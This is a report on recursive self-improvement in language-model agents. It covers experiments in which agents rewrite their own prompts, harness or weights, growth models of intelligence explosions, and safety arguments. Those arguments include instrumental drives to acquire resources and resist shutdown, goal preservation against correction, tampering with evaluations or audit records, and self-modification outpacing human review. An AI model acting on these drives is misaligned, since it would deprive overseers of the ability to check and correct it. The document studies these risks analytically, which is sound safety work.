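# Recursive Self-Improvement as a Safety Concern: What Experiments on Language-Model Agents Told Only to Improve Themselves Can Test

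## What a self-improvement experiment without a task is

In recursive self-improvement, an AI system's gains make it better at producing further gains. Computer scientists have written about it since the 1960s, mostly as theory and often as a warning, because a machine that can design a better machine might improve faster than people can follow. Language models have allowed researchers to run and observe small versions of the process. In one family of experiments, most of them from 2025 and 2026, researchers give a language model the means to rewrite its own instructions, code or internal numbers. They give it no outside task and record what it changes, whether it gets better at anything, and whether it ever stops.

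### The agent and its changeable parts

A language model takes in text and returns text. A language-model agent is a language model run in a loop with tools that let it act. It reads a file or the output of a command, chooses an action, sees the result and repeats until a stopping condition is met. In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a survey of 1,250 papers, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) also define agents by this loop, counting a model with tools, memory and repeated turns as an agent but not a model that is called once.

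A model's weights are the numbers that training sets. The harness is the code, tools, memory and instructions around the model that make it an agent. In *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026) write the agent at time *t* as a pair (θₜ, Σₜ), where θ is the weights and Σ is the harness, which they call the scaffold. They divide Σ into prompts, memory, tools and control logic. An agent can in principle change its weights or any part of its harness, and these are quite different kinds of change.

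The system prompt is the easiest part to change because it is prose, a set of standing instructions that the model reads before every conversation. Memory is whatever the agent stores and can look up later, such as notes on what failed last time. Tools and control logic are ordinary software. *RSI-Env* (Qu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) starts its agent with a very simple harness, which sends the model the task and the history so far, carries out one action, adds the result to the history and repeats. The agent has one tool for running commands and another for summarising the history when it grows too long. It can write a better harness, and will run on the new code from then on.

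An agent's weights are harder to change than its harness. An agent can assemble training examples and pass them to a training service, which returns an altered model. It can also edit the weights directly. *Self-Upgrading Embodied Agents* (2026) describes an agent that looks for a direction in its own hidden states, the intermediate values a model computes while producing an answer, and shifts one layer of its weights along that direction without training. Ren and colleagues observe that changes to the weights tend to be slow and expensive and to affect the model's behavior globally, while changes to the harness are quicker and easier to undo. Most of the experiments leave the weights unchanged, as outside researchers usually must when a company offers a model only as an online service.

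Ren and colleagues reserve "self-improvement" for durable changes to an agent's weights or harness, based on signals that the agent's own activity produced. This excludes changes to its temporary state, such as additions to the conversation or revisions to a plan, which every agent makes as it works and normally loses when the job ends.

### Four design choices

Four choices define any experiment of this kind: what the agent may change, what the designers tell it, who judges the changes, and what carries over to the next round. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI: A Survey* (Wu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar list to relate methods to one another: their update targets, feedback, inheritance and external control.

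Experiments differ in how much they let the agent change. In *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, Stroganov (2026) lets a model rewrite only its system prompt, which starts empty. Even then, the company serving the model may have added instructions and safety layers that a researcher can neither see nor remove. Qu and colleagues let the agent edit both its weights and its harness, but not passwords, the evaluation or the version record. This restriction also helps with safety, because the agent cannot raise its scores by tampering with the evaluation as long as the restriction holds.

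Judging a change means deciding whether to keep it and finding out whether it was an improvement. Stroganov leaves both to the model, which proposes a new prompt, tries it out and approves it during the run. In the design of Qu and colleagues, an outside controller accepts any version the agent submits that loads and produces output. The controller also measures ability with tests hidden from the agent, but the results don't affect acceptance, so a change that makes the agent worse can still pass. In scored self-improvement, designers pick a benchmark (a fixed set of problems with a score) and use the score both to measure improvement and to decide which changes to keep.

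At minimum, the changed part itself carries over to the next round. Stroganov adds a handover message in which the model explains to its successor what it changed and why. Qu and colleagues preserve far more: the journal, the experimental code and the records of failed attempts. If nothing carried over, ten rounds would be ten separate first attempts. Meng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *RSIGym*, therefore treat carrying accepted changes into later cycles as a requirement of recursive self-improvement.

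A system is self-improving only if its improver, the part that proposes and selects changes, is itself changed. *A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (2025) points out that an earlier system, ADAS, did not meet this condition, because the agent that did the tasks was rewritten by a separate agent that never rewrote itself. Qu and colleagues compare runs in which each accepted version becomes the improver for the next round with runs in which a stronger outside model, which never changes, is the improver throughout. The outside-model runs are a useful baseline, but they are closer to ordinary engineering than to self-improvement.

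### One round, step by step

Each round, the agent first reads its current system prompt or code and whatever its predecessors left behind. It then drafts a change. To test the draft, it can talk to a copy of the model running under the new prompt, or give the new version problems it has written. Based on the results, it keeps the draft, discards it or tries another. If it keeps the draft, the new version becomes current, and the agent hands over its notes.

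Suppose an agent starts with an empty system prompt and no goal except to become better. It drafts one line, "Say so when you are unsure", and tests it by asking two copies of itself, one with the line and one without, the same question with no known answer. It prefers the more candid reply and saves the change. The next round starts with that line in the prompt and a note on why it is there. The agent itself chose candour as the aim, devised the test and judged the result, and it used only one question to do so.

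Designers limit each run. Stroganov allows up to 50 test conversations and 20 drafts per round and, by default, 20 rounds per run. Qu and colleagues allow ten rounds of at most three hours each. The agent can end a run earlier with a declared stop, a statement that further changes to itself are not worth making. Stroganov gives the agent a tool for this, and Qu and colleagues give it a fixed phrase. An agent that declares a stop may end up very similar to one that reaches the limit, but only a declared stop shows that the agent decided to stop.

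Every step is partly random. In Qu and colleagues' notation, an update specifies which parts to change and how, and the next version is drawn from a distribution of possible successors, because training and tool use both have random elements. The same edit, or the whole run, can turn out differently when repeated, which is a reason to be careful with results from a single run.

### How much of a goal the agent receives

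Designers' instructions to the agent vary by degree. The table gives an example of each degree from the instructions that Stroganov and Qu and colleagues used.

| Degree | Example of the wording | What the agent must settle for itself |
|---|---|---|
| No goal | "There is no assigned goal." | Whether to change anything, and everything after that |
| "Become better", undefined | "Your task is to create a better version of yourself." | What "better" means, how to test for it, when to stop |
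| A named capability | "Improve reliable reasoning on unfamiliar tasks" | Which concrete problem to work on, and what would show progress |
| A visible benchmark | "Improve exact-match accuracy on AIME 2026" (a set of 30 competition mathematics problems) | How to raise the score |

Some instructions fall between the rows. Stroganov also asks models to make themselves "happier", which suggests a direction but is as undefined as "better". In Qu and colleagues' open setting, the agent is told to improve its capabilities in a direction it chooses, while avoiding losses elsewhere. This is similar to "become better" but puts more emphasis on skill, so an agent that spent its rounds clarifying its values would be departing from the instruction, which it would not be under Stroganov's wording.

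An outside task is a piece of work, or a score on one, that someone other than the agent has set as the measure of success. By this definition, the first two rows have no task, even though one of the instructions uses the word "task", and the last row has one. An instruction that names a capability to improve is a borderline case. The designers have chosen the direction, but the agent sees no test or score and has to invent both the problem and the evidence. It is reasonable to treat these experiments as a related kind, since they also lack a score, though the agent is not free to choose its aim.

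The two rows without a task also need to be distinguished from each other, because "no instruction at all" and "the sole instruction is to improve" support different inferences. An agent told to improve is following its instruction when it modifies itself, so it is unsurprising that it makes changes, and the useful observations are which changes it makes and whether it stops. When an agent has no instruction, its decision to change anything is also informative.

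It is hard to give a language model no instruction at all, because it needs some text to respond to, and that text has to explain the tools. In the no-goal wording, Stroganov tells the model that it isn't being asked to improve anything and may declare itself finished at once. But the wording also introduces tools for drafting, testing and committing new versions of the model's own system prompt, and a model that starts drafting may do so only because the tools suggested it. Models trained to be useful assistants also tend to look for something useful to do. "No goal" therefore means only that the prompt states no goal, and the model may still have one.

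In a pure self-improvement experiment, an agent can change itself and has no outside task. The designers either tell it only to improve or give it no goal at all. This report bases that definition on the experiments' design because the phrase "pure self-improvement" has no settled meaning. Chen and colleagues complain that the vocabulary of self-improvement has grown faster than the ideas behind it. They list self-refine, self-reward, self-play, self-evolve and several other terms, but not "pure self-improvement".

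### When self-improvement is recursive

The blog post *Recursive Self-Improvement* distinguishes iteration, self-improvement and recursive self-improvement. An agent that edits some code and reruns the test is iterating, and the next task starts from the same agent as before. If it adds a tool that later tasks will use, it has improved itself. The improvement is recursive only if the lasting change also makes the agent better at producing further improvements. Repeating a round many times therefore does not make the process recursive, though people often assume it does.

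If an agent's ability rises by the same amount *g* in every round, it has gained *ng* after *n* rounds, possibly without any recursion. If each round instead adds a fixed fraction *r* of the agent's current ability, that ability is multiplied by (1 + *r*)ⁿ after *n* rounds. The entry *recursive self improvement* on the discussion forum LessWrong draws this contrast between a linear succession of improvements and steps that each yield more than the last.

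The test for recursive improvement is whether the agent's tenth version finds better changes than the original would have found from the same position. Gains need not grow exponentially. They can even shrink from round to round while every change helps with the next, because good changes may become harder to find. Gains can also grow for reasons unrelated to recursion, such as a larger budget or luck. A rising curve is therefore not enough to show recursive improvement, and Wu and colleagues likewise hold that repeated optimisation alone does not establish it.

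AI companies often use "recursive self-improvement" to mean something much bigger than an agent revising its own system prompt. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) uses "full" recursive self-improvement to describe systems that can build their own successors entirely, which would include designing and training a new model. An agent that only revises its prompt leaves its weights unchanged, and results about one kind of system do not automatically apply to the other.

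### A fixed judge or a movable one

Improvement is always relative to some standard, and Chen and colleagues organize their survey mainly by whether that standard stays fixed. In bounded self-refinement, the system changes but is evaluated against a fixed external standard, so the process can converge and others can check it. In open-ended recursive self-improvement, the criteria or machinery of improvement change along with the system, and there is no fixed reference point. They report that nearly all of the 1,250 papers they collected study the bounded kind.

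Removing the task makes an experiment more open-ended, because the task supplied the outside standard. An agent told to become "better" has to decide what counts as better, and it can decide differently next time. How much the agent changes as a judge depends on what it is allowed to modify. If its weights are frozen, the same underlying model judges every round, and only its instructions and notes can change. An agent that retrains itself and then continues as the improver also changes the model that does the judging.

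The experimenters can still apply a fixed standard of their own by running hidden tests that never influence which changes survive. The agent's notion of progress can then change freely, and the tests show whether it still matches anyone else's. Stroganov's runs have no such test in the loop, so checking whether a committed prompt was any better required a separate audit afterwards, in which models were again the judges.

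## Why self-improvement is thought dangerous

Writers on AI worried about self-improving machines decades before anyone could build one, and they gave four main reasons. Each improvement might help the machine make the next, until it was far more capable than people. Whatever its goals, it might gather resources and resist shutdown. It might stop people from correcting those goals, or fail to preserve them when building a successor. And it might change faster than people could check the changes. These worries are largely independent, since a machine that improves slowly can still resist correction, and one with harmless goals can still change too quickly for people to oversee.

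### Good's intelligence explosion

The mathematician Irving John Good gave the argument about acceleration its classic form. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1966) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, and Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow. He was hopeful about this, and his paper opens by claiming that human survival depends on building such a machine early. But he added the condition, quoted in Vernor Vinge's essay *Technological Singularity*, that the machine must be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

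Even if every machine can design a slightly better one, the gains can shrink until ability levels off. The philosopher David Chalmers filled this gap in the reasoning with a premise he called the proportionality thesis. *The Singularity May Be Near* (2017) summarises it as the claim that increases in intelligence bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design the next generation. The computer scientist Toby Walsh replied that being good at a task is different from being good at improving one's ability at it. A strong chess program may be useless for writing chess programs.

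Eliezer Yudkowsky, who popularised the term "recursive self-improvement", defined it as a process in which the capacity to improve also grows, according to *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026). In blog posts from 2008, he argued that such a process would probably either slow to a stop or accelerate sharply, because growth at a pace people could follow would require returns to diminish at just the right rate.

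Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) expresses the speed of improvement as the skilled effort going into improving the system divided by its "recalcitrance", or how hard it is to improve. Once the system does most of the work on itself, that effort rises with its ability. Whether progress then speeds up depends on how quickly recalcitrance rises.

### How large each gain must be

Suppose an agent gains 10 points in its first round, and in each later round it gains *g* times as much as in the one before. Its total gain after *n* rounds is 10(1 − gⁿ)/(1 − g), or 10*n* if *g* is 1.

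| *g* | Total after 3 rounds | Total after 10 rounds | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 17.5 | 20.0 | Approaches 20 |
| 0.9 | 27.1 | 65.1 | Approaches 100 |
| 1 | 30.0 | 100.0 | Rises by 10 every round |
| 1.2 | 36.4 | 259.6 | Rises by more every round |

If *g* is below 1, the total can never pass 10/(1 − g), however long the agent runs. In *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016), Walsh argues against Good using the case of *g* = 0.5, where each improvement is half the size of the last and a system could improve itself forever without more than doubling its intelligence.

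After three rounds, the totals for 0.9, 1 and 1.2 are within about nine points of each other, even though the 0.9 agent is levelling off and the 1.2 agent is accelerating. Noise in a short run could easily hide the difference.

The value of *g* also depends on the scale, so people who agree on all the data can still disagree about whether progress is accelerating. An agent that starts at 50 points and improves by 20% each round gains 10 points, then 12, then 14.4, so *g* is 1.2. On a logarithmic scale, the same agent gains equal amounts every round and *g* is 1. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) gives the example of chess programs, which have improved roughly linearly in Elo, the standard chess rating. Elo is logarithmic, so their odds of beating a fixed opponent have improved exponentially.

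### What happens in continuous time

Economists often model the loop with the equation dA/dt = cAʳ, where *A* is ability, *c* is a positive constant and *r* determines how strongly present ability affects the rate of progress. Ord works through the cases:

- If *r* is below 1, growth is slower than exponential. At *r* = 0 it is linear, and at *r* = ½ it is quadratic.
- If *r* is exactly 1, growth is exponential, so ability rises by the same percentage each year.
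- If *r* is above 1, the percentage itself rises, and ability goes to infinity at a finite date.

If ability *A* starts at 1 and *c* is 0.1 per year, then after nine years ability is about 2.1 for *r* = ½, 2.5 for *r* = 1 and 10 for *r* = 2. With *r* = 2, ability reaches 100 after 9.9 years, and the equation has no finite solution at ten years.

The thresholds for *g* and *r* mark different things. When *r* is between 0 and 1, each year still adds more than the year before, even though the percentage gain is falling. The equation produces no ceiling for any *r*, which Ord attributes to its simple form. He notes that it is easy to add a damping term that stops growth. Such a term could represent many things, including limits on training data, chips, neural networks or intelligence itself. He doubts that anyone working on these models expects a real system to reach infinity, and thinks they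 expect the models to fit only part of the growth.

Ord's own contribution concerns the generation time, which is how long each round of the self-improvement loop takes. In practice, improvement comes in steps, because an AI system must finish a change before it can benefit from it. If each step takes at least some minimum time, only finitely many steps fit before any given date, so ability stays finite no matter how large the steps become.

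He illustrates this with an old model by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, in which AI researchers run on computers whose speed they keep doubling. The first doubling takes two years, the next one year, then six months, and so on, so infinitely many doublings would take four years in total. If no doubling can take less than a month, the process speeds up for a few steps and then settles at one doubling a month, which is extremely fast but only exponential. Ord thinks it plausible that progress would keep accelerating as machines replace people in the loop, then continue at a steady high rate, and then plateau.

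He also considers the setup used in most self-modification experiments, in which a fixed model repeatedly redesigns the harness around it. Each round can be very short, but the harness is a small part of what makes an AI system good at AI research, so he expects some improvement and thinks a takeoff very unlikely. A run that levels off is therefore weak evidence against an explosion that would involve training new models.

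### Where the loop stands now

Economists have tried to estimate whether the feedback in real AI development is strong enough to accelerate it. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask when AI progress would speed up even if outside inputs, such as human researchers and computing power for training, stopped growing. They call this self-sustaining acceleration and reserve "intelligence explosion" for ability becoming infinite in finite time. They distinguish both from full automation of AI research, which might not accelerate progress if new ideas became hard enough to find.

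The loop in their model has three links. More capable AI adds to research effort. More research effort improves algorithms, so training needs less computing power to reach a given level of ability. Better algorithms make the next models more capable. Acceleration sustains itself if the product of the three links' strengths exceeds 1.

One estimate of the feedback loop has three links: research effort raises algorithmic efficiency, efficiency raises capability, and capability raises research effort. It measures capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, and uses existing data to estimate the first two links. Algorithmic efficiency and research effort have each roughly tripled every year, so the first link has a strength of about 1, meaning that 10% more effort eventually gives about 10% more efficiency. The second has a strength of about 6.5,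 meaning that a 1% rise in efficiency adds about 0.065 of a point on the index. For each gain to lead to another at least as large, the three strengths must multiply to at least 1. The third would therefore have to be at least 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each extra point of capability would have to raise research effort by at least about 15%.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate that each point on the capability index currently raises productivity by about 9%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores sixteen points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from February 2025. Anthropic staff reported that a recent model made them four times as productive, and a fourfold gain over sixteen points is about 9% per point. The gain would have had to be about ninefold to reach 15% per point, the rate at which progress would sustain itself. Each point of capability now leads to about 0.6 of a further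 point, so the loop amplifies progress but does not sustain it.

This estimate depends heavily on uncertain inputs. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and a lower one would put the loop further below the threshold. But they also expect the effect of each point to be growing, and an average over sixteen points would hide a recent rise. The figure for algorithmic progress matters even more; they use a tripling every year but also cite an estimate of tenfold. If the tenfold figure is right and nothing else changes, the return to research is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to roughly 7%, below their estimate of 9%. In a 2026 note for METR, a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, two of the economists call the calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out an extended and rapid acceleration.

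Their model also allows for growth that speeds up only temporarily. Suppose the computing needed for training is the sum of what two processes use, and AI can improve only one of them. If both start out using the same amount, reducing the improvable one's use to zero halves the total, and then the gains stop. An acceleration might also be confined to skills useful for improving algorithms, while skills that matter to the wider economy lag behind.

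### The case for diminishing returns

*Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), by the philosopher David Thorstad, is the most sustained case against an intelligence explosion. Thorstad argues that an extraordinary claim about growth needs extraordinary evidence, and that the evidence we have counts against it. Good ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. For example, economists have estimated that doubling chip density at the usual rate takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. A process with several necessary parts is also limited by the part that is hardest to improve, and physical limits eventually constrain growth. Thorstad adds that huge increases in computing power have brought much smaller increases in performance in areas such as chess and weather forecasting.

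The problem of scale applies to Thorstad's last point. If chess ratings are logarithmic, playing strength could grow quickly while ratings grow slowly. This weakens his evidence but does not support his opponents, since nobody has shown that playing strength is the better measure of intelligence.

The more difficult reply is that ideas do become harder to find, but this doesn't settle the matter. In a standard growth model that Ord describes, dA/dt = δ · L^λ · A^(1 − β), where *A* is now the efficiency of AI systems, *L* is research labour and δ is a constant. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas become harder to find, and λ is below 1 if researchers get in each other's way. With a fixed number of human researchers, growth is slower than exponential because the exponent on *A*, 1 − β, is below 1.

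If AI systems do the research on a fixed stock of computers, doubling their efficiency lets the same computers run twice as many of them, so *L* rises in proportion to *A*. The total power of *A* then becomes 1 + λ − β. With the illustrative values β = 0.5 and λ = 0.8, the power is 0.5 under human research, so the growth rate falls over time, but 1.3 under automated research, so the growth rate rises. This happens even though ideas become harder to find at the same rate in both cases.

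The dispute is thus about whether λ is larger than β, and whether anything else limits the loop. Thorstad's examples show that β is well above zero, but they don't cover the case where the supply of researchers grows with the quality of their results, because human research has never worked that way.

This reply does not answer his point about bottlenecks. AI research requires experiments run on computers, and more automated researchers would have to share the same machines. If labour is a poor substitute for computing power, each added researcher contributes less than the last. Cunningham and colleagues report that an attempt to estimate how well one substitutes for the other was inconclusive.

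Agents may also run out of easy work. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an agent that helps optimise an algorithm to a robot that helps pick apples, and discuss the common observation that agents have so far picked only the low-hanging fruit. If so, a burst of improvements may reflect how much easy work people had left undone, and it would be a mistake to expect progress to continue at the same rate.

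### Which "self" improves?

Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, asks what the "self" in "self-improvement" refers to. He starts with how recent models learned to program and do mathematics. A model produces an answer, software checks it, and training reinforces the kind of text that led to correct answers. This works well when a computer can verify the solution. Salvaggio argues that models trained this way aren't necessarily improving at everything else that self-improvement would require.

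The agents in a group are usually copies of one model with the same training, and he expects their choices to converge if their only input is their own output. Useful recursion needs varied input and some signal of what counts as better, and at present people supply much of both. As evidence, he cites a test in which agents attempted research questions from unpublished papers. They managed the engineering but kept pursuing approaches that had plainly failed.

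One reply is that Good's argument only needs a machine that designs a better one, even if the two are different machines. Ord also counts such cases as recursive self-improvement, even when people still do most of the work. If the system is a whole company, the loop can include its staff, computers and models. Salvaggio's question then becomes which parts people must still supply, and for how long.

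Another reply is that few real loops are closed. When an agent runs a program or trains a small model, the result doesn't come from the agent's own opinion. The narrow acceleration that Cunningham and colleagues describe would also need only the skills that improve algorithms, many of which are easy to verify. That kind of acceleration could happen even if Salvaggio is right about the limits of current training.

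His objection applies best to an agent that sets its own goal and judges its own results without an outside test. Such an agent might only amplify its model's existing tendencies, and its record of successful changes would look much the same whether it did that or actually improved.

### Why different goals might lead to the same behaviour

The usual explanation of why a more capable machine would do harm begins with instrumental goals, which an agent pursues because they help it achieve something else. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that agents with almost any goal would tend to improve themselves, acquire resources and protect themselves from interference. His example was a chess-playing robot. It cannot win games while it is switched off, so without special precautions it has a reason to resist being switched off. It also has a reason to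 obtain more computing power, because that would help it win.

Bostrom developed the argument in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), where he claimed that intelligence and final goals are independent, so a highly intelligent agent could have almost any goal, good or bad. He also claimed that a few instrumental goals are useful for most final goals, and listed survival, keeping one's goals intact, better thinking, better technology and more resources. On this account, some dangerous behaviour doesn't require bad intentions. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) likewise treats self-improvement as an instrumental goal of almost any artificial general intelligence (a system with broad, human-like abilities).

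Whether self-improvement helps an agent depends partly on how much time it has. Suppose an agent can solve one problem a day, or spend two days improving itself and then solve one and a half a day. Over ten days, it solves 12 problems if it improves first and 10 if it starts at once. Over five days, it solves 4.5 if it improves first and 5 if it starts at once. The calculation is the same for any kind of problem, which is why the argument covers so many goals. But an agent with a short job or a goal that is easy to complete has little reason to improve itself.

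The argument thus depends on an agent that has goals about the future and chooses actions for their long-term effects. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) therefore makes only a conditional claim, that more resources or continued operation could be useful to a system, depending on its objective and constraints. It doesn't follow that every capable AI must seek power. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (Turner et al., 2021) proves a related result, that in environments with certain symmetries, most possible objectives make it best to keep options open, which includes avoiding shutdown. The theorem is about agents that choose perfectly, and a trained language model may not.

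The best objection is that language models may not have the kind of stable goals the argument requires. A model learns to continue text and then to respond in ways its trainers prefer, and it can seem to pursue quite different goals in different conversations. Defenders reply that companies are training models to complete longer and longer jobs, and that planning, persistence and good use of resources help a model succeed at them. This reply makes stable goals more plausible in future agents than in a chatbot, but does not establish that either has them.

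Omohundro meant tendencies that appear unless something counteracts them, so a well-designed agent can lack them without contradicting his claim. An agent told to improve itself isn't an example of such a tendency, because it is following an instruction.

### Keeping goals through a change

An agent that can modify itself can change its own goals, but Omohundro and Bostrom both argued that it would usually keep them. An agent judges a proposed change by the goals it has now. If it wants to protect forests, it will expect a version of itself that is indifferent to forests to protect fewer of them, so it has a reason to reject the change. For the same reason, it might resist people who try to correct its goals, which is dangerous if its designers got the goals wrong. Bostrom allowed for exceptions, for example when other agents would reward it for adopting different goals.

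Tom Everitt and colleagues examined the argument formally in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016). A utility function assigns a number to each outcome, and a rational agent chooses the action with the highest expected number. They compared three ways in which an agent able to rewrite this function could evaluate the future:

- It scores future outcomes with whatever utility function it will have by then. Such an agent has a reason to adopt a function that gives every outcome the highest score.
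- It uses its present function but ignores how a modification would change its later actions. It may then damage its goals by accident, because it sees no cost in doing so.
- It uses its present function and correctly predicts how its modified self would act. In this case it has no reason to make a modification that its present goals count as harmful.

Goal preservation thus holds for the last kind of agent, but not for rational agents in general. The theorem assumes that the agent has an explicit utility function and predicts correctly.

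Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine may rewrite any part of its own code, but only after it has proved that the rewrite is beneficial. Every change is then an improvement by the machine's own standard, provided that its assumptions about the world are true. This safeguard is very strict, but it is nearly useless in practice because such proofs are rarely available for useful changes to a large program.

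In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (2013), Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described a deeper problem. Suppose an agent acts only when it can prove that an action is safe, and it wants to build a successor with the same rule and the same system of logic. It can't foresee every action the successor will take, so it needs to prove in general that whatever the successor proves safe is safe. But by Löb's theorem, published in 1955, a consistent system of logic can prove "if this statement is provable, it is true" only for statements that it can already prove. The agent therefore can't prove in general that whatever its own logic proves is true. It can trust a successor with a weaker logic, but then each generation reasons less powerfully than the last. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff suggested partial workarounds but did not claim to have solved the problem.

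No language-model agent works by proof, so the theorem doesn't prevent one from changing itself. But it is still hard in practice for an agent to vouch for a successor it can't fully predict. An agent that revises its own system prompt can at least read the aims written there, but it can't simply read or copy whatever aims are in its weights. If it trains a new model, it faces the same problem as human developers, who can't be sure what their training has produced.

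Small failures can accumulate. If each handover has an independent 99% chance of keeping a goal intact, the goal survives ten handovers about 90% of the time and a hundred only about 37%.

This argument predicts danger both when goals persist and when they change, but in different circumstances. Persistence is dangerous if the goals were wrong to begin with, and change is dangerous if they were right. A critic could complain, with some reason, that the argument predicts danger either way, even though evidence for one outcome is evidence against the other in the same agent. Ord mentions an especially bad combination, in which one misaligned AI deliberately corrupts every system that comes after it.

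### Changes faster than the checks

The argument about oversight, that a system may change itself faster than people can check the changes, assumes the least about the system's goals. Suppose reviewers can check 20 changes a week, and a system makes 10 changes in its first week and 20% more each week after that. It exceeds the reviewers' limit in week five. By the end of week ten it has made about 260 changes, of which about 86 are still unchecked. A system that makes a steady 25 changes a week would have 50 unchecked changes by then, so the worry applies even if self-improvement never leads to an explosion.

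Sienicki and Sienicki describe the problem as a gap between the capabilities of AI systems and people's capacity to understand, monitor and interrupt them. The gap widens if capabilities grow faster than that capacity. They point out that neither quantity has an agreed scale. They add that a widening gap doesn't by itself show that control is inadequate, since there may be a safe margin to begin with.

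Counting changes also understates the difficulty, because some changes affect earlier checks. Pu, Gao and colleagues (2026) warn in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* that changing the mechanism that produces improvements may invalidate earlier verification. A reviewer who approved the old mechanism has learned little about what the new one will do. If the system can also alter its audit records or the procedure for undoing changes, a later revision can weaken oversight directly. Limits on editing, like those of Qu and colleagues, guard against this.

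According to Ord, if AI research speeds itself up, capabilities would probably advance faster than safety research, or faster than a company and society can respond. With larger jumps between models, people would also lose the chance to learn from the harms of moderately powerful ones. Anthropic accepts that systems able to build their own successors might increase the risk of people losing control.

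A developer can control how fast changes take effect by requiring approval for each one, limiting monthly progress or stopping the process at fixed points. Ord lists such measures, and they would prevent the simple backlog in the example. But they take time, and a developer with a rival may not want to accept the delay. AI systems could also help with the checking, so that the capacity for review grows with the number of changes. That helps only if the checkers are trustworthy and don't miss the same problems as the system they check.

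### Conitzer on whether anyone can call it safe

The computer scientist Vincent Conitzer argues in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026) that nobody is in a position to say it is safe. He doesn't try to show that an intelligence explosion will happen, and accepts that the process may fizzle out.

Conitzer starts with a small trial. As an ordinary user, he asked an AI system to train the largest language model it could, and it trained a small one from scratch without further help. When he asked for improvements, it tried several, apparently with some success. The resulting model was far weaker than the system that built it. He takes the trial as evidence that AI can carry out many of the necessary steps automatically, but not that it has radically new ideas.

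His main evidence comes from a meeting in October 2026, where he joined a group asked to list the conditions under which starting recursive self-improvement would make sense. The suggestions ranged from repairing weaknesses in computer security, through stopping an AI from taking over most of the universe with space probes, to a deep understanding of how to align advanced AI with human interests. He concludes that the participants had different outcomes in mind, and distinguishes three:

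- a much stronger version of present AI, which acts mainly in the digital world;
- an AI that acts in the physical world directly, for instance by running robot factories, but still reasons in terms people can understand;
- an AI whose concepts are beyond people altogether, so that they could not give it useful feedback even if it asked.

Better computer security is a sensible preparation for the first of these outcomes but would do little about the last. Choosing adequate safeguards requires knowing which outcome to expect, and Conitzer knows of no good argument that settles this. He thinks no list of conditions can justify the claim of safety until there is one.

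Conitzer considers two responses. The first is to have AI do the safety research. But if people hand over that work completely, their last safety task is to build the AI that does it, and they must get it right without understanding the situations it will face. The second is to keep people involved, but Conitzer doubts that they could follow the process or resist a persuasive system's advice. He asks whether a judge deciding on bail would ever overrule a simple program that labels the defendant high-risk, and expects people to find it even harder to contradict a superhuman AI about its successor.

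One can reply that developers rarely know where a technology will lead, and that they can avoid having to predict the final outcome by proceeding in stages and testing each version before they allow the next. But this works only if the stages are small enough, and the tests good enough, to give warning in time. Conitzer notes that leading models have recently shown safety failures that he is not sure anyone clearly anticipated. The lack of understanding he describes is a reason not to call self-improvement safe, but it doesn't justify confidence in disaster either. How much risk is acceptable is a separate question.

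To explain why anyone might start such a process under these conditions, Conitzer models two developers who each decide whether to begin. Starting gives a developer a benefit of 1, but each process causes both developers an expected damage of *D*. If damages add up, each developer gains by starting whenever *D* is below 1. But when *D* is above ½, both are worse off if they both start than if neither does. Between those values they face a Prisoner's Dilemma. Conitzer also considers the opposite assumption, that two processes are no more dangerous than one, because either all such processes end in disaster or none do.

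| Expected damage *D* | If damages add up | If two processes are no worse than one |
|---|---|---|
| ¼ | Both start, and each gains ½ | Both start, and each gains ¾ |
| ¾ | Both start, and each loses ½ | Both start, and each gains ¼ |
| 1½ | Neither starts | Either neither starts, or both start and each loses ½ |

Conitzer compares the bottom right cell to two tenants in a house that may be extremely flammable. Neither would light a candle if the other didn't. But if one tenant lights candles anyway, the other loses nothing by doing the same, since the house will burn or not regardless. He thinks developers could end up in that cell out of habit, having pushed ahead together for years when the risks were smaller, and that they should be able to agree on the safer outcome. The right course in his model depends on *D*, and he doesn't think anyone understands the risks well enough to say what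 *D* is.

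## From the arguments to claims an experiment can test

The arguments about self-improvement mostly concern machines that nobody has built, and no experiment on a present-day agent can settle them. An experiment can test smaller claims that the arguments rely on, such as whether an agent tries to get access it doesn't need, or whether one change helps it find the next. Whether the designers gave the agent a task strongly affects which of these claims an experiment can test.

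### Why an experimenter would remove the task

An agent told to raise its score on a set of programming problems might rewrite its memory, ask for more computing time and stop after six rounds. The pursuit of a higher score could explain all three actions, since a better memory helps with the problems, more computing time allows more attempts, and the agent may stop because its score has levelled off. An observer would learn that the agent pursues a score competently, but little about what it would do without one.

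Without the score, the agent's choices depend mainly on the model's training and the wording of the prompt. They therefore reveal more of the model's disposition, which Kaplan (2026) defines in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* as its stable tendencies to behave in particular ways. His examples include refusing dangerous requests, accepting shutdown and passing up chances to expand its own access.

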